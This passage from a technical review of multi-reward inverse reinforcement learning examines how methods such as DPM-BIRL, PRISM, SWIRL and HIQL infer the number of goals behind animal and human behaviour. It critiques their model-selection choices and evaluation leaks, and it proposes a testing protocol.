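The Dirichlet process is a prior that sets no limit on the number of rewards. Once M − 1 demonstrations have labels, the next one joins cluster k with probability nₖ / (M − 1 + α), where nₖ is the number of demonstrations already in cluster k, and opens a new cluster with probability α / (M − 1 + α). A larger concentration parameter α makes new clusters more likely. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 3.1 for 12 demonstrations, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, regardless of what the demonstrations contain.

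In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim combined the Dirichlet process prior with Bayesian IRL in a method called DPM-BIRL. It assumes that the reward doesn't change within a demonstration, and samples from the joint distribution of labels and rewards by repeating two moves.

One move reconsiders which cluster a demonstration belongs to. Suppose four of the driver's trips share a cluster whose reward gap favours the fast road by 1.43, and α = 1. The method takes the one on which the driver chose the safe road five times. With probability 1/4, it proposes a new cluster for that trip and draws the cluster's reward from the prior. If the drawn gap is −1, the trip becomes nearly 800 times as probable, so the method accepts the new cluster. If the drawn gap is +2, the trip becomes only 9% as probable, and the method accepts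 with that probability. The other move shifts each cluster's reward slightly towards values that better fit its demonstrations, with some random noise.

When a new demonstration arrives, DPM-BIRL can assign it either an existing reward function or a new one, so it can infer a goal that none of the earlier demonstrators had. The averaging rule of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues cannot add a new reward function.

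### Tests with too few and too many rewards

Choi and Kim tested their method on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. Two preferred to drive fast and avoid collisions but favored different lanes, and the third drove slowly and hit other cars. The methods learned from three 40-step trajectories from each driver. The table gives averages over ten data sets. The value lost is how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward performs under the true reward.

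| Method | Clusters found | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reward for every trajectory | none | 0.52 |
| EM with K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM with K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior on rewards | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior on rewards | 3.1 | 0.36 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of clusters, K, because it often got stuck with two drivers in one cluster. Extra clusters made it easier to separate them. A poor result for a given K may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a wrong K, and comparing fits across K without many restarts doesn't distinguish the two.

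A harder test used three games of *Mario Bros.* from each of four people with different playing styles. DPM-BIRL found five clusters. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's three games into a pair and a single game. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's game as an error. But the enemy killer's two clusters both had rewards of +1.00 for killing an enemy and a negative value for coins (−1.00 and −0.42), and simulated players who followed these rewards collected nearly the same number of coins. The cluster with one game is therefore hard to distinguish from the pair.

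*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of prior with neural-network rewards. Its test grid had 32 × 32 squares, with rewards that depended on the colours of neighbouring squares. Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number of rewards from one to six, with 16 demonstrations of eight steps for each, and compared models that inferred the number with models that fixed it at 2 or 5. Overestimating or underestimating the number made the learned policies worse, and the performance of the models that inferred it depended less on the true number. Mone and colleagues also found in robot tests that a wrong K harms policies.

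These results show that inferring K works better than fixing it at a poor guess, but the analyst still has to choose α, which influences the inferred K. With three true rewards, Bighashdel and colleagues got the best policies when α was between 0.5 and 1. Larger values produced more rewards and worse policies. For their 48 demonstrations, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1, so the best policies came from priors that were already roughly right about the number of rewards. The researchers could identify these settings only because they knew the true rewards.

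### Why the count creeps upward

A Dirichlet-process model can overcount contexts even when its description of each context is exactly right. The coin-tossing driver, who has only one context, shows why. The correct description of n trips is a single cluster, but n other descriptions each put a different trip in a cluster of its own. Each of these has α/(n − 1) times the prior probability of the single cluster, so together they have about α times its prior probability, however large n is.

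Collecting more trips does not resolve this. Each five-junction trip has probability 1/32 under coin tossing. A new reward drawn from the prior makes some trips more probable, such as five fast choices in a row, and others less. The ratio of the new-reward probability to the coin-tossing probability averages exactly 1 over the driver's trips, because the new-reward probabilities of the 32 possible trips add up to 1. The odds of one loner (a trip with its own reward) against none therefore stay near α. With α = 1, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer never settles above about 50%.

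Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove in general that if the data come from a finite mixture and α is fixed, the model's probability for the true number of clusters does not converge to 1. Their theorem covers any finite set of possible observations, which includes demonstrations of a fixed length in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The extra clusters tend to be tiny, like the single game in the Mario test. Many researchers delete them, but Miller and Harrison left open whether that gives a reliable count. They add that the model still estimates the distribution of the data very well, and that the mistake is using it to count clusters. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises their theorem.

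*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimated number of components can converge to the true number if α is treated as unknown and given a suitable prior, because the estimate of α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But when there are several components, the proof requires that no observation could have come from two of them. Boltzmann-rational agents never meet this condition, because they take every action with some probability under every reward.

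Another remedy is a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, K, which finds the true number if the model of each component is exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, prove that this guarantee fails if the component model is even slightly wrong. Under mild conditions, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components then goes to zero as the data grow. If the prior sets a maximum K, the estimate typically ends up at that maximum.

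They also show this in practice with data drawn from two bell curves, after replacing 1% of the points with draws from a differently shaped distribution. The estimated number of components kept rising as they added data. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the same kind of model found the known number of cell types from 100 cells, then more and more as they added the rest of the 3,008.

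The theorem does not carry over directly to demonstrations of a fixed length, because it requires every finite mixture to have a unique set of components, and this fails once K is larger than the 2K − 1 limit allows. Instead, the length of the demonstrations caps the number of contexts needed to fit them perfectly. If a driver's hurry varies by degrees from trip to trip, three contexts are always enough to fit trips of five identical junctions perfectly, and longer trips would need more. The analyst would find more contexts in longer recordings even though the driver had not changed.

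Switching models have the same problem. Pohle and colleagues simulated animals with two true states and added structure that a basic hidden Markov model ignores, such as outliers, differences between individuals, slow changes over time, and state durations that don't fit the Markov assumption. Extra states can account for this structure, so AIC and BIC often select too many.

Habit can lead BIC to accept a context that doesn't exist. On trips of two junctions, the driver who has no contexts but repeats the previous choice 82% of the time looks exactly like a driver with two contexts. The second context raises the log-likelihood by 0.22 per trip, so BIC accepts it from about the eleventh trip, even with a penalty for two extra parameters. By comparison, it needs 900 trips to find a weak real context.

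Surplus contexts are harmless for some purposes. Pohle and colleagues point out that analysts forecast share prices well with models whose states nobody believes are real. The number matters when someone wants to interpret the contexts as goals. For that use, Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion can reliably pick a sensible number, and they recommend weighing the criteria together with the study's aim, expert knowledge and checks of the model's fit.

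### Reading PRISM's scores

PRISM, the switching model that uses a recurrent neural network, is a good case for applying these doubts. Sheng and colleagues fitted it with one to six rewards to the mouse labyrinth and to BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations by people steering a robot arm remotely. The scores are held-out log-likelihoods per step, averaged over five folds and three random seeds.

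| K | Mouse labyrinth | BridgeData V2 | BridgeData gain over K = 1 | ln K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

Neither column peaks, so the scores didn't determine K. Sheng and colleagues used three rewards for the mice because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, and they interpreted the third reward as exploration. Three also matched the number in earlier work on the same mice. They say the gains level off from K = 4, but the step from four to five still adds 0.041, more than twice what BIC would require. For the robot they used four rewards because a fifth produced very brief segments that they could not name. These are sensible reasons for drawing a readable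 figure, but weak evidence about how many goals there are. The match between the three rewards and the expected goals is also less impressive because the expectation helped set the number.

The more serious problem is that PRISM's network uses the current action to weight the rewards, as the example of the driver who tosses coins showed. The paper doesn't give the formula for its score, but the natural one is the log of the weighted average of the probabilities that the rewards give to the action taken. If those weights come from the network, the action also leaks into the score.

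If the network that weights the K rewards receives the action being scored as input, this leak can raise the score by as much as ln K per step, even if the demonstrator's goals never change. Suppose one policy fits the data, and the possible actions are sorted into K groups so that in every state each group has a total probability of 1/K. Reward k can then produce the same policy restricted to group k, which makes every action in that group K times as probable as before. For each action, the network puts all the weight on the reward for that action's group. The score rises by ln K per step, but the model predicts the demonstrator's next action no better than before.

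BridgeData's gains follow ln K closely. Since the leak can add at most ln K to a score, subtracting ln K gives a lower bound on the same fitted model's forecast score without the leak. The bounds for K = 2 to 6 are −2.51, −2.53, −2.55, −2.58 and −2.62, compared with a score of −2.52 for a single reward. Only the bound for K = 2 is higher than the single-reward score, by 0.016. The leak-free scores may be higher than these bounds, but the table doesn't show that they are.

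The training scores support the same conclusion. Extra parameters usually widen the gap between training and test scores, but on BridgeData the gap is 0.070 with one reward and 0.066 with six, despite six times as many reward entries. Sorting actions into groups would produce this result, because each reward then has to fit only its own share of the actions and the effective number of parameters barely changes.

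The labyrinth scores are harder to interpret. The gain at K = 3 is 0.22, a fifth of ln 3. Some of it may be real, because penalties on rapid changes in the weights, applied only to this data, limit relabelling at every step. A leak also isn't inevitable, since a version that replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer scored −0.871, the same as a single reward. But the floor at K = 3 is −1.74, worse than guessing evenly among four moves, so it doesn't rule out chance-level prediction. For the same reason, PRISM's reported lead over SWIRL (−0.65 against −0.73) doesn't establish which model better predicts a mouse's next move.

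For the robot data, Sheng and colleagues turned camera images into 2,048 discrete states and the arm's movements into 32 discrete actions. They named the four recovered contexts approach or depart, grasp, carry, and idle, and they report sharp boundaries that were consistent across objects and settings. They take this as a sign that discrete goals are a general feature of purposeful behaviour. However, the recorded actions include the gripper's command, so a network that reads the action can separate closing the gripper from moving the arm without any reward. Arm movements also continue for many steps, so labels based on them persist too. The segments may describe the phases of the movement accurately even if the robot had a single goal throughout, such as putting the cup on the plate.

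### A test protocol

A sound test begins by scoring only actions that the model hasn't seen. At each step the score should be

log Σₖ P(zₜ = k | everything before the action at step t) · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

A mixture model gets these weights from Bayes' rule, a Markov switching model gets them from the forward pass alone, and PRISM could get them from the previous action. The analyst can also check the score quickly, without retraining, by feeding the model each possible action in turn. If the resulting probabilities add up to more than 1, the score isn't a forecast.

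The next check compares the real data with data simulated from a single reward. The analyst fits one reward, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size and shape as the real one, and runs the whole procedure on it for every K. If the score on the simulated data also rises with K, the rise on the real data is little evidence for several contexts. This test would detect PRISM's leak without anyone reading the code. A stricter version adds a habit to the simulated agent, because habit is a likely source of spurious contexts. To test whether three contexts are better than two, the analyst simulates from the two-context fit instead.

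Contexts that pass should reappear when the analyst refits the model. Refitting with different random seeds shows whether the search is stable, provided the analyst picks the best run by its training score and leaves the test data alone. Fitting each half of the demonstrations separately shows whether the rewards depend on particular demonstrations. Before comparing the halves, the analyst has to put the rewards into the same standard form and pair up the contexts. There are 6 ways to pair three contexts and 720 ways to pair six, so the best pairing will look fairly good by chance. Running the same split on the simulated single-reward data shows how good a match chance alone produces.

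Lastly, the analyst should count steps per free parameter. The labyrinth's 119,000 steps give 104 for each free reward parameter at K = 3. PRISM's network adds about 50,000 weights, lowering this to 2.3. On BridgeData, the four rewards have about 254,000 free parameters, and with 2,048 states to represent, the network as described would have about 300,000 weights. The average also overstates the data available for rare contexts, which matter most here. If one of the three labyrinth contexts is in force only 5% of the time, its reward has 16 steps per parameter, and far fewer at nodes the mice seldom visit.

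## Do the rewards recovered from animals match known drives, and do they recur?

Experimenters can make a mouse thirsty and then check whether the model recovers a "water" reward, which should appear in thirsty mice and fade in others. Studies based on taxi records or robot demonstrations lack this check.

The mouse labyrinth in the earlier sections comes from Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Its 127 nodes form a tree of 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends. The first junction connects to the home cage, and one dead end holds a water port, where ten thirsty mice could drink at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that walked inwards and turned at random would reach the port one time in 64, but within the first hour the mice were taking the shortest route. Ten more mice explored the same maze without water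 restriction. They had little reason to visit the port, so they serve as a control.

### What the models found in the maze

Several groups have fitted switching models to these recordings, but they prepared the data and chose the number of contexts, K, in different ways.

| Method | Mice | Data | K | Reason for K | Names given to the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIQL | Water-restricted | 200 short trips | 2 | Lowest BIC | Thirsty, tired |
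| HIQL | Unrestricted | 207 short trips | 2 | Lowest BIC | Exploring, tired |
| SWIRL | Water-restricted | 238 stretches of 500 steps | 3 | Simplicity | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM | Water-restricted | 238 stretches of 500 steps | 3 | Two known goals, and comparison with SWIRL | Water, home, explore |

Dynamic IRL, the model with smoothly drifting weights, came before all of these. Sheng and colleagues report that it identified the same three modes as PRISM. But when Zhu and colleagues refitted it with one to four goal maps, the extra maps improved held-out predictions only slightly for the thirsty mice and not at all for the unrestricted ones.

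Under HIQL's "thirsty" reward, the mouse takes the shortest path to the port, and under its "tired" reward, it returns to the entrance and stays there. The thirsty context is most probable at the start of a trip and then gives way to the tired one. SWIRL and PRISM recover similar rewards, plus a third that spreads the mouse's visits over the rest of the maze.

SWIRL's rewards depend on the previous location as well as the current one. In the water context, reaching the port has a high reward wherever the mouse came from. In the explore context, a mouse already at the port gets 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues note that this fits the 90-second rule. However, a mouse that arrives at the port from elsewhere still gets 0.7 in the explore context, so that context also includes considerable interest in water.

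Sheng and colleagues report an average log-likelihood per step on held-out data of −0.73 for SWIRL, −0.65 for PRISM and −0.87 for their own method with a single reward. Guessing evenly among the four moves would score −1.39. The models therefore typically give the mouse's actual move a probability of 48%, 52% and 42% respectively, against 25% for guessing. PRISM's figure may not be a true forecast, for the reason given in the previous section. Ke and colleagues score SWIRL with the forward pass alone, so SWIRL's lead over a single reward is better evidence than PRISM's.

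### Removing the thirst

The comparison between the two groups of mice is the only one in the maze that manipulates a drive. Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to each group separately. In the unrestricted mice, the first reward favored wandering in the labyrinth, and the second again favored returning home. If HIQL had also recovered a reward for the port in these mice, "thirsty" would have been the wrong name for it.

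The result shows that the fitted rewards respond to thirst, but it is weaker evidence that the mice switch between two goals. The maze has a single exit to the home cage, so any mouse that enters and returns must travel inwards first and outwards later. A model with two rewards can assign one to each direction, which would produce the "thirsty, then tired" sequence even if the mouse had planned a round trip from the start. There is also no independent measure of fatigue to support the label "tired".

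The data preparation in the earlier studies may also have helped produce a tidy pair of goals, because choosing similar trips makes that result more likely. Ke and colleagues describe the trips used in those studies as clustered, stereotyped and only about 20 steps long. Two hundred such trips contain about 4,000 steps, compared with 119,000 in the longer recordings.

The oddest result is the "exploring" context in unrestricted mice. According to Zhu and colleagues, a mouse in this context is more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to continue exploring. Its chance of continuing is therefore below 50%, so the context lasts fewer than two steps on average. It is hard to call something so brief a motivation, especially in a model that plans about 100 steps ahead.

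A stricter test would pool the data from all twenty mice, hide which group each belonged to, and check whether the thirsty context was common in one group and rare in the other. The recordings can also be used to test whether the water context within the thirsty group reflects thirst and knowledge of the port. If it does, it should become more probable once 90 seconds have passed since the last drink. SWIRL does not receive that time as an input, so the pattern could fail to appear.

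Researchers had already used ordinary IRL to compare animals under different conditions. Ke and colleagues cite two examples. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) found different strategies in fed and unfed worms, and a study of rats found that their inferred rewards changed after training. In both cases the experimenter knew each animal's condition and could fit one reward per condition. These results support the idea that IRL can detect a drive, but they do not test whether a model can find the drive without being given the animal's condition.

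### How much the agreement is worth

Several models find water, home and exploration, but they all describe the same ten mice, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the models also come from two research groups, one in Freiburg (HIQL and PRISM) and one at Georgia Tech (SWIRL). PRISM uses K = 3 partly because SWIRL did, so the matching number of contexts is not an independent finding. SWIRL's test scores level off only beyond K = 4. The fourth reward splits exploration into two similar maps, and Ke and colleagues kept three rewards for simplicity.

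The agreement also weakens when the data preparation changes. Ke and colleagues ran a version of their model equivalent to HIQL on the long recordings. It switched contexts rapidly, labelled some stretches "water" although the mouse never reached the port, and found many "home" stretches with no clear interpretation. In the full SWIRL model, water segments consistently end near a port visit. But port visits aren't an independent check on those segments, because the model lets the chance of switching depend on location and gives the port a high reward, so it could learn to end a water segment there.

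The models agree even though they assume different discount factors (0.95 for SWIRL, 0.97 for PRISM and 0.99 for HIQL), which correspond to planning about 20, 33 and 100 steps ahead. This suggests that the broad locations of the rewards are robust, although their sizes are not comparable between models. Home and the port are the only two special places in the maze, so a method that finds where directed trips end is likely to find both.

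A more basic difficulty is that the single-reward models in these comparisons don't account for where the mouse came from. Suppose a mouse at a T-junction never turns back and chooses evenly between the other two exits. If it arrives from each direction equally often, a model based only on its current location gives each exit a probability of one third, with a loss of ln 3 = 1.10 per step. A model that also uses the previous location has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The 0.41 improvement comes entirely from the habit of not turning back, since the mouse's goal never changes.

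SWIRL's lead over the single reward in the maze is 0.14 per step, which memory alone could explain. Even a model without memory of the previous location could gain up to 0.17 in this example by using one context for travelling inwards and another for travelling outwards. The comparison lacks a control with a single reward that depends on the last two locations. Memory appears to matter in its own right, since Ke and colleagues found that extending SWIRL's memory from two locations to three or four improved its test scores while the contexts stayed nearly the same.

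A mouse that does not yet know the maze could also appear to change goals. Ke and colleagues assume that the mice acted optimally because they learned the maze quickly, but a thirsty mouse that has not yet found the water port has to search for it. This search would look like exploration even though the mouse wanted water the whole time.

Neither SWIRL nor PRISM reports a test on new mice. Both held out stretches of recording, and because each mouse has about 24, a random split leaves others from the same mouse in the training data. The scores therefore show that the rewards carry over to new recordings of mice already in the training data. Fitting the rewards to nine mice and using them unchanged to predict the tenth would show whether they carry over between animals. Comparing rewards fitted to early and late hours would show whether a mouse's rewards are stable over time.

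Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, applied a different kind of model to the labyrinth recordings. It describes behaviour as a changing combination of motifs, features of movement that several tasks can share. They used SWIRL to divide the recordings into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, then inferred a reward for each. The model recovered the main features of those rewards, but this can't confirm the three contexts because the analysis started from them.

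They also built an idealised map that placed reward only at the port for water-seeking, only at the cage for home-seeking, and uniformly at a low level for exploration. Both their recovered rewards and the reference rewards had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map, so the three-drive map accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the inferred rewards (0.4² = 0.16). Some of the mismatch may not matter for behaviour, because the inferred water reward is spread along the routes to the port, and potential shaping can move reward along a route without changing what the mouse does.

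### Different strategies for the same drink

Evidence from outside the maze supports the idea that mice switch between distinct ways of behaving. Zoe Ashwood, who led the work on dynamic IRL, also led *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (2022). That study fitted hidden Markov models to the choices of mice that repeatedly judged a visual stimulus. In one state the mice relied on the stimulus, and in others they tended to favour one side. The states typically lasted tens to hundreds of trials and were similar across mice.

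Zhu and colleagues cite this study as a reason to model abrupt switches instead of the gradual drift in dynamic IRL. But the study classifies strategies, not rewards. A mouse that ignores the stimulus may want its reward as much as before but be paying less attention. The finding supports switching between policies, which could come from a change in goals, attention or beliefs.

HIQL's other data set comes from nine water-restricted mice that chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had completed at least 20 trials and got 75% of the last 15 right, the water moved to the other spout. Zhu and colleagues described the mouse's state by its choices and their outcomes over the previous three trials, because that length of history predicted held-out trials best. BIC supported either two or three contexts, and they chose three because three were easier to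 interpret biologically.

| Context | After a success | After an error | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | Usually repeats the choice | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Tends to repeat the choice | Switches about half the time | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

The overall rate of correct choices was 74%. The difference in accuracy between contexts largely follows from how the trials were labeled, so it does little to check the labels. A mouse that always repeated a success and switched after an error would make one mistake each time the water moved, so it would be right on at least 95% of trials in blocks of 20 or more. Selecting the trials that look most like this strategy will therefore select mostly correct ones.

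The experimenters never changed what the mice were working for, and a mouse that always wants water could behave in all three ways. Exploration occurs mostly just after the water has moved, when the mouse has good reason to doubt which spout works, so it fits a change of belief at least as well as a change of goal. The disengaged context might reflect lower thirst, since the mice drink as they go, but then the amount drunk or the time since the start of the session would have to predict when the context occurs.

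For this data set, Zhu and colleagues show a fitted policy for each of the nine mice, and the mice behaved similarly. They also say that their fitting procedure removes the need to match contexts between mice afterwards. If it does this by starting every mouse's fit from a shared solution, some of the similarity could come from that starting point, since EM tends to settle near where it begins. The similarity is still the most direct evidence from these models that contexts recur in different animals, though the contexts may not be goals.

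### Dopamine as an outside check

A brain signal that isn't used to fit the model is a better test, because the fitting can't force the model to match it. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, recorded mice wandering in an empty arena. They measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions, and divided the behaviour into short units such as grooming, sniffing and running. They showed that a simulated agent using the dopamine signal as its reward could reproduce the transitions between these units.

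Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to 159 of these recordings. They kept the nine most common units, treated the current unit as the state and the next one as the action, and compared each recovered reward with the average dopamine level for each transition. With five contexts, the correlations were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. They merged consecutive identical units, so nine units allow at most 72 transitions. With 72 independent pairs, chance alone would often give a correlation of up to about 0.23. Two of the five correlations are clearly above chance, one is slightly above, and two are indistinguishable from it.

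They chose five contexts because the test score levelled off there, but five was also the largest number they compared, so it is hard to tell whether the score had stopped rising. The timing of the contexts matched the original study. Contexts that reward pausing became more common later in the recordings, as the mice slowed down. This is a useful consistency check, but it uses the same behaviour the model was fitted to.

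The dopamine data give no clear reason to prefer five contexts to one. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used the same recordings to fit a model that has no switching contexts and gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of one fixed number. The model's average rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, while the five SWIRL correlations average 0.27. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the analyses differ, including in the number of behavioural units.

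A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 9% of the variation in dopamine. Wu and colleagues also compared the shapes of the distributions, and their skewed reward model matched the dopamine data more closely than a Bayesian IRL method did. They chose a skewed distribution because earlier research had found that dopamine signals are skewed, so the closer match partly reflects that choice.

It is also unclear how much of the correlation depends on inferring a reward at all. On the standard account, dopamine signals reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal receives and what it expected. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the reward formula from the section on unlimited data rearranges to

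log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] − v(s)

The right-hand side is the average prediction error when the agent takes action a in state s. If dopamine signals this error and the mouse is Boltzmann-rational, average dopamine should follow the logarithm of how often the mouse makes each transition, whichever of the many possible rewards is the true one. Counting transitions is enough to estimate that logarithm. Wu and colleagues compare their results with other ways of learning a reward, but this count is the harder baseline. IRL adds information about dopamine only if its rewards predict the signal better than the counts do.

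### Movements that recur in new tasks

The motif study tests recurrence more strongly, though in movements rather than goals. Wang and colleagues used recordings by Tian and colleagues (2026) of macaques copying figures on a touchscreen. They trained their model on one monkey's single strokes and practised figures, grouped the single strokes into 19 clusters, and tested whether strokes in new, more complex figures matched those clusters. On average, 86.9% of the strokes in a new figure matched. A reference method that used the known stroke labels reached 90.3%, and an untrained version of the model did much worse.

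The test could have failed, because the monkey might have invented new strokes for the new figures. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a match on separate recordings and kept the new figures out of training. A situational value would need to pass a test much like this one, in which the learned components are fixed in advance and then checked against a new task. But the result comes from one monkey, and it shows only that the monkey reuses strokes, which are ways of moving the hand. It does not show that the monkey has several reasons for drawing.

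Wang and colleagues conclude from their wider results, which include mice moving freely in a cage, that natural behaviour is better described as a continuous mixture of motifs than as abrupt switches. Zhu and colleagues concluded the opposite from the labyrinth. The two claims are partly about different timescales. The cage recordings have 30 frames a second, and a mouse can sniff while it walks. In the labyrinth, a trip to the water port takes many steps, and the mouse cannot go home at the same time.

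Wang and colleagues' evidence for continuous mixing in the cage recordings comes from a test of whether models could tell a mouse's real movements from mismatched ones. Their model did best, but they refitted the motif weights to the movements in each new recording before scoring them. This test therefore also did not show that the model could predict movements in advance. The model has 64 weights at every frame to fit 16 numbers, the horizontal and vertical velocities of eight body parts. A smoothness penalty limits how freely the weights can fit the movements, but the movements still helped to set the weights used to recognise them.

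## What has been found when the demonstrators are people?

Data sets of human behaviour often contain many people and only a few observations of each, whereas the ten thirsty mice in the labyrinth had the same need and each provided hours of behaviour. If a model finds several rewards in such human data, the reason may be that different people want different things, or that each person wants different things in different situations.

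In four hypothetical towns, drivers take the fast road half the time overall. A hurried driver takes it at 90% of junctions and a cautious driver at 10%. The table shows how often a driver makes the same choice twice.

| Town | Drivers | Same choice at two junctions on one trip | Same choice at the first junction on two different days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Half are always hurried, half always cautious | 82% | 82% |
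| B | Everyone is hurried on a random half of their trips | 82% | 50% |
| C | Half are hurried on 80% of their trips, half on 20% | 82% | 62% |
| D | Half take the fast road 74% of the time on every trip, half 26% | 62% | 62% |

With one trip per driver, towns A, B and C produce exactly the same data, and a mixture model with two rewards fits all three equally well. Telling them apart requires a second trip by the same driver. Town C is also easy to confuse with town D. Town C's drivers all have the same two rewards and differ only in how often they are in a hurry, but fitting one reward to each driver would give two opposite types with reward gaps of ±1.05, as in town D. Recognising town C requires several choices per trip and several trips per driver.

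The trips also have to be far enough apart. If a driver is hurried for a month because of a new job, two trips in that month will make the hurry look like a permanent trait.

Some of the studies in earlier sections fixed the answer in advance. In the highway experiment, one person acted out every style, and Crawford and Pendakur assigned each shopper to a type with one set of preferences. The 12 people who taught a robot about hot stoves each did the exercise only once.

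### One trip per taxi

Nguyen and colleagues had only one trip from each of 59 Singapore taxis, and assumed that all the drivers shared the same two rewards and the same rule for switching between them. This assumption can't be tested with one trip per taxi, because the same trips could come from some drivers who always prefer the detour and others who never take it.

They used two rewards because, when they tried three, two of them came out similar. Whether two rewards come out similar depends on what the features can express. Six of the seven features only record whether a segment belongs to a particular named road, and the seventh is the distance to the destination. The detour reward gives a weight of 30.5 to Depot Road and 23.7 to Jalan Bukit Merah. These weights describe the route but don't explain it, since a driver might take Depot Road to avoid traffic or because a passenger asked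 for it. They also don't apply to trips in another part of the city, where neither road appears.

### A changed mind or a planned stop

A driver who takes a detour might have changed goals on the way or always planned to stop somewhere. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied how observers choose between such explanations. Participants watched animated dots move through simple mazes with marked goals, and were told to think of the dots as intelligent aliens. The researchers compared participants' judgements with those of four models. Three assumed Boltzmann-rational planning and inferred the goal by Bayes' rule, but differed in the goals they allowed. The fourth was a heuristic that used only the last move.

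In the first experiment, 16 people judged the alien's goal partway along its path. In the second, 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, on data not used to fit the model.

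| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change at any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments. In one type of trial, an alien went around a wall instead of through a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B, and then turned towards B. People first thought it was heading elsewhere, since it had not taken the shorter way, and switched to B after the turn. The model accounts for this by allowing the alien's goal to change.

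People saw changes of goal more readily when they judged an earlier goal than when they judged the current one. The best-fitting probability of a change was 0.65 per step for earlier goals and 0.25 for current goals, although the paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking about earlier goals may have encouraged people to think in terms of changing goals. The instructions also differed, because the group judging earlier goals learned that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

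In the third experiment, the changing-goal model was too flexible. It treated a detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes on the next trip. People instead became more confident that the alien had an intermediate stop as more of its paths passed through the same square, especially when the detour was long. They were least likely to infer a stop when the paths had no intermediate square in common. Baker and colleagues compare this to a commuter who passes the same market whether coming from the office or the doctor.

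The model with a stop needs only one reward, defined on a larger state that records whether the alien has made its stop yet. In this experiment, therefore, a fixed goal with a richer state predicts people's expectations better than a goal that switches. However, the experimenters drew the paths, so the results show which goals observers attribute to an agent, not whether those goals are correct. People who name the contexts a model has recovered make a similar judgement, and they might see more or fewer changes depending on what they have been asked to look for.

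### Ten drivers with fifty drives each

Researchers later applied the gradient method of Ramponi and colleagues to people whose identities they knew. Ten people each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds in a traffic simulator, about five and a half hours of driving in total. The reward's three features penalised changing lanes, being close to the car in front, and failing to move to a free right-hand lane.

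With four rewards, the method put three drivers in a group that overtook slow cars and returned to the right. Five others formed a group that cared mostly about a clear road ahead and rarely used the right lane, and the last two drivers each had their own group. When the researchers allowed more groups, the new ones had nearly the same reward weights as existing ones. This suggests that four groups were enough to describe these drivers with these features, though other features could divide them differently.

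The researchers also trained a model to copy each driver's actions and tested it on the other drivers in the same group, whose actions it often failed to predict. They concluded that drivers with the same goals can behave differently, but an incorrect grouping would produce the same failure. As another check, they trained a new policy on each group's reward. Drivers in the group usually scored close to the trained policy, and drivers from other groups scored worse. In one group, though, training failed and the policy did worse than the human drivers.

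These scores use the same drives that determined the rewards. With 50 drives per person, the analyst could run a stronger test by assigning each driver to a group using half of the drives and checking whether the other half leads to the same group. The halves would have to come from different days to show that the difference lasts. Because the method gives each person one reward, it can't show whether anyone's goals varied between drives.

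### Sixty-five years at one dam

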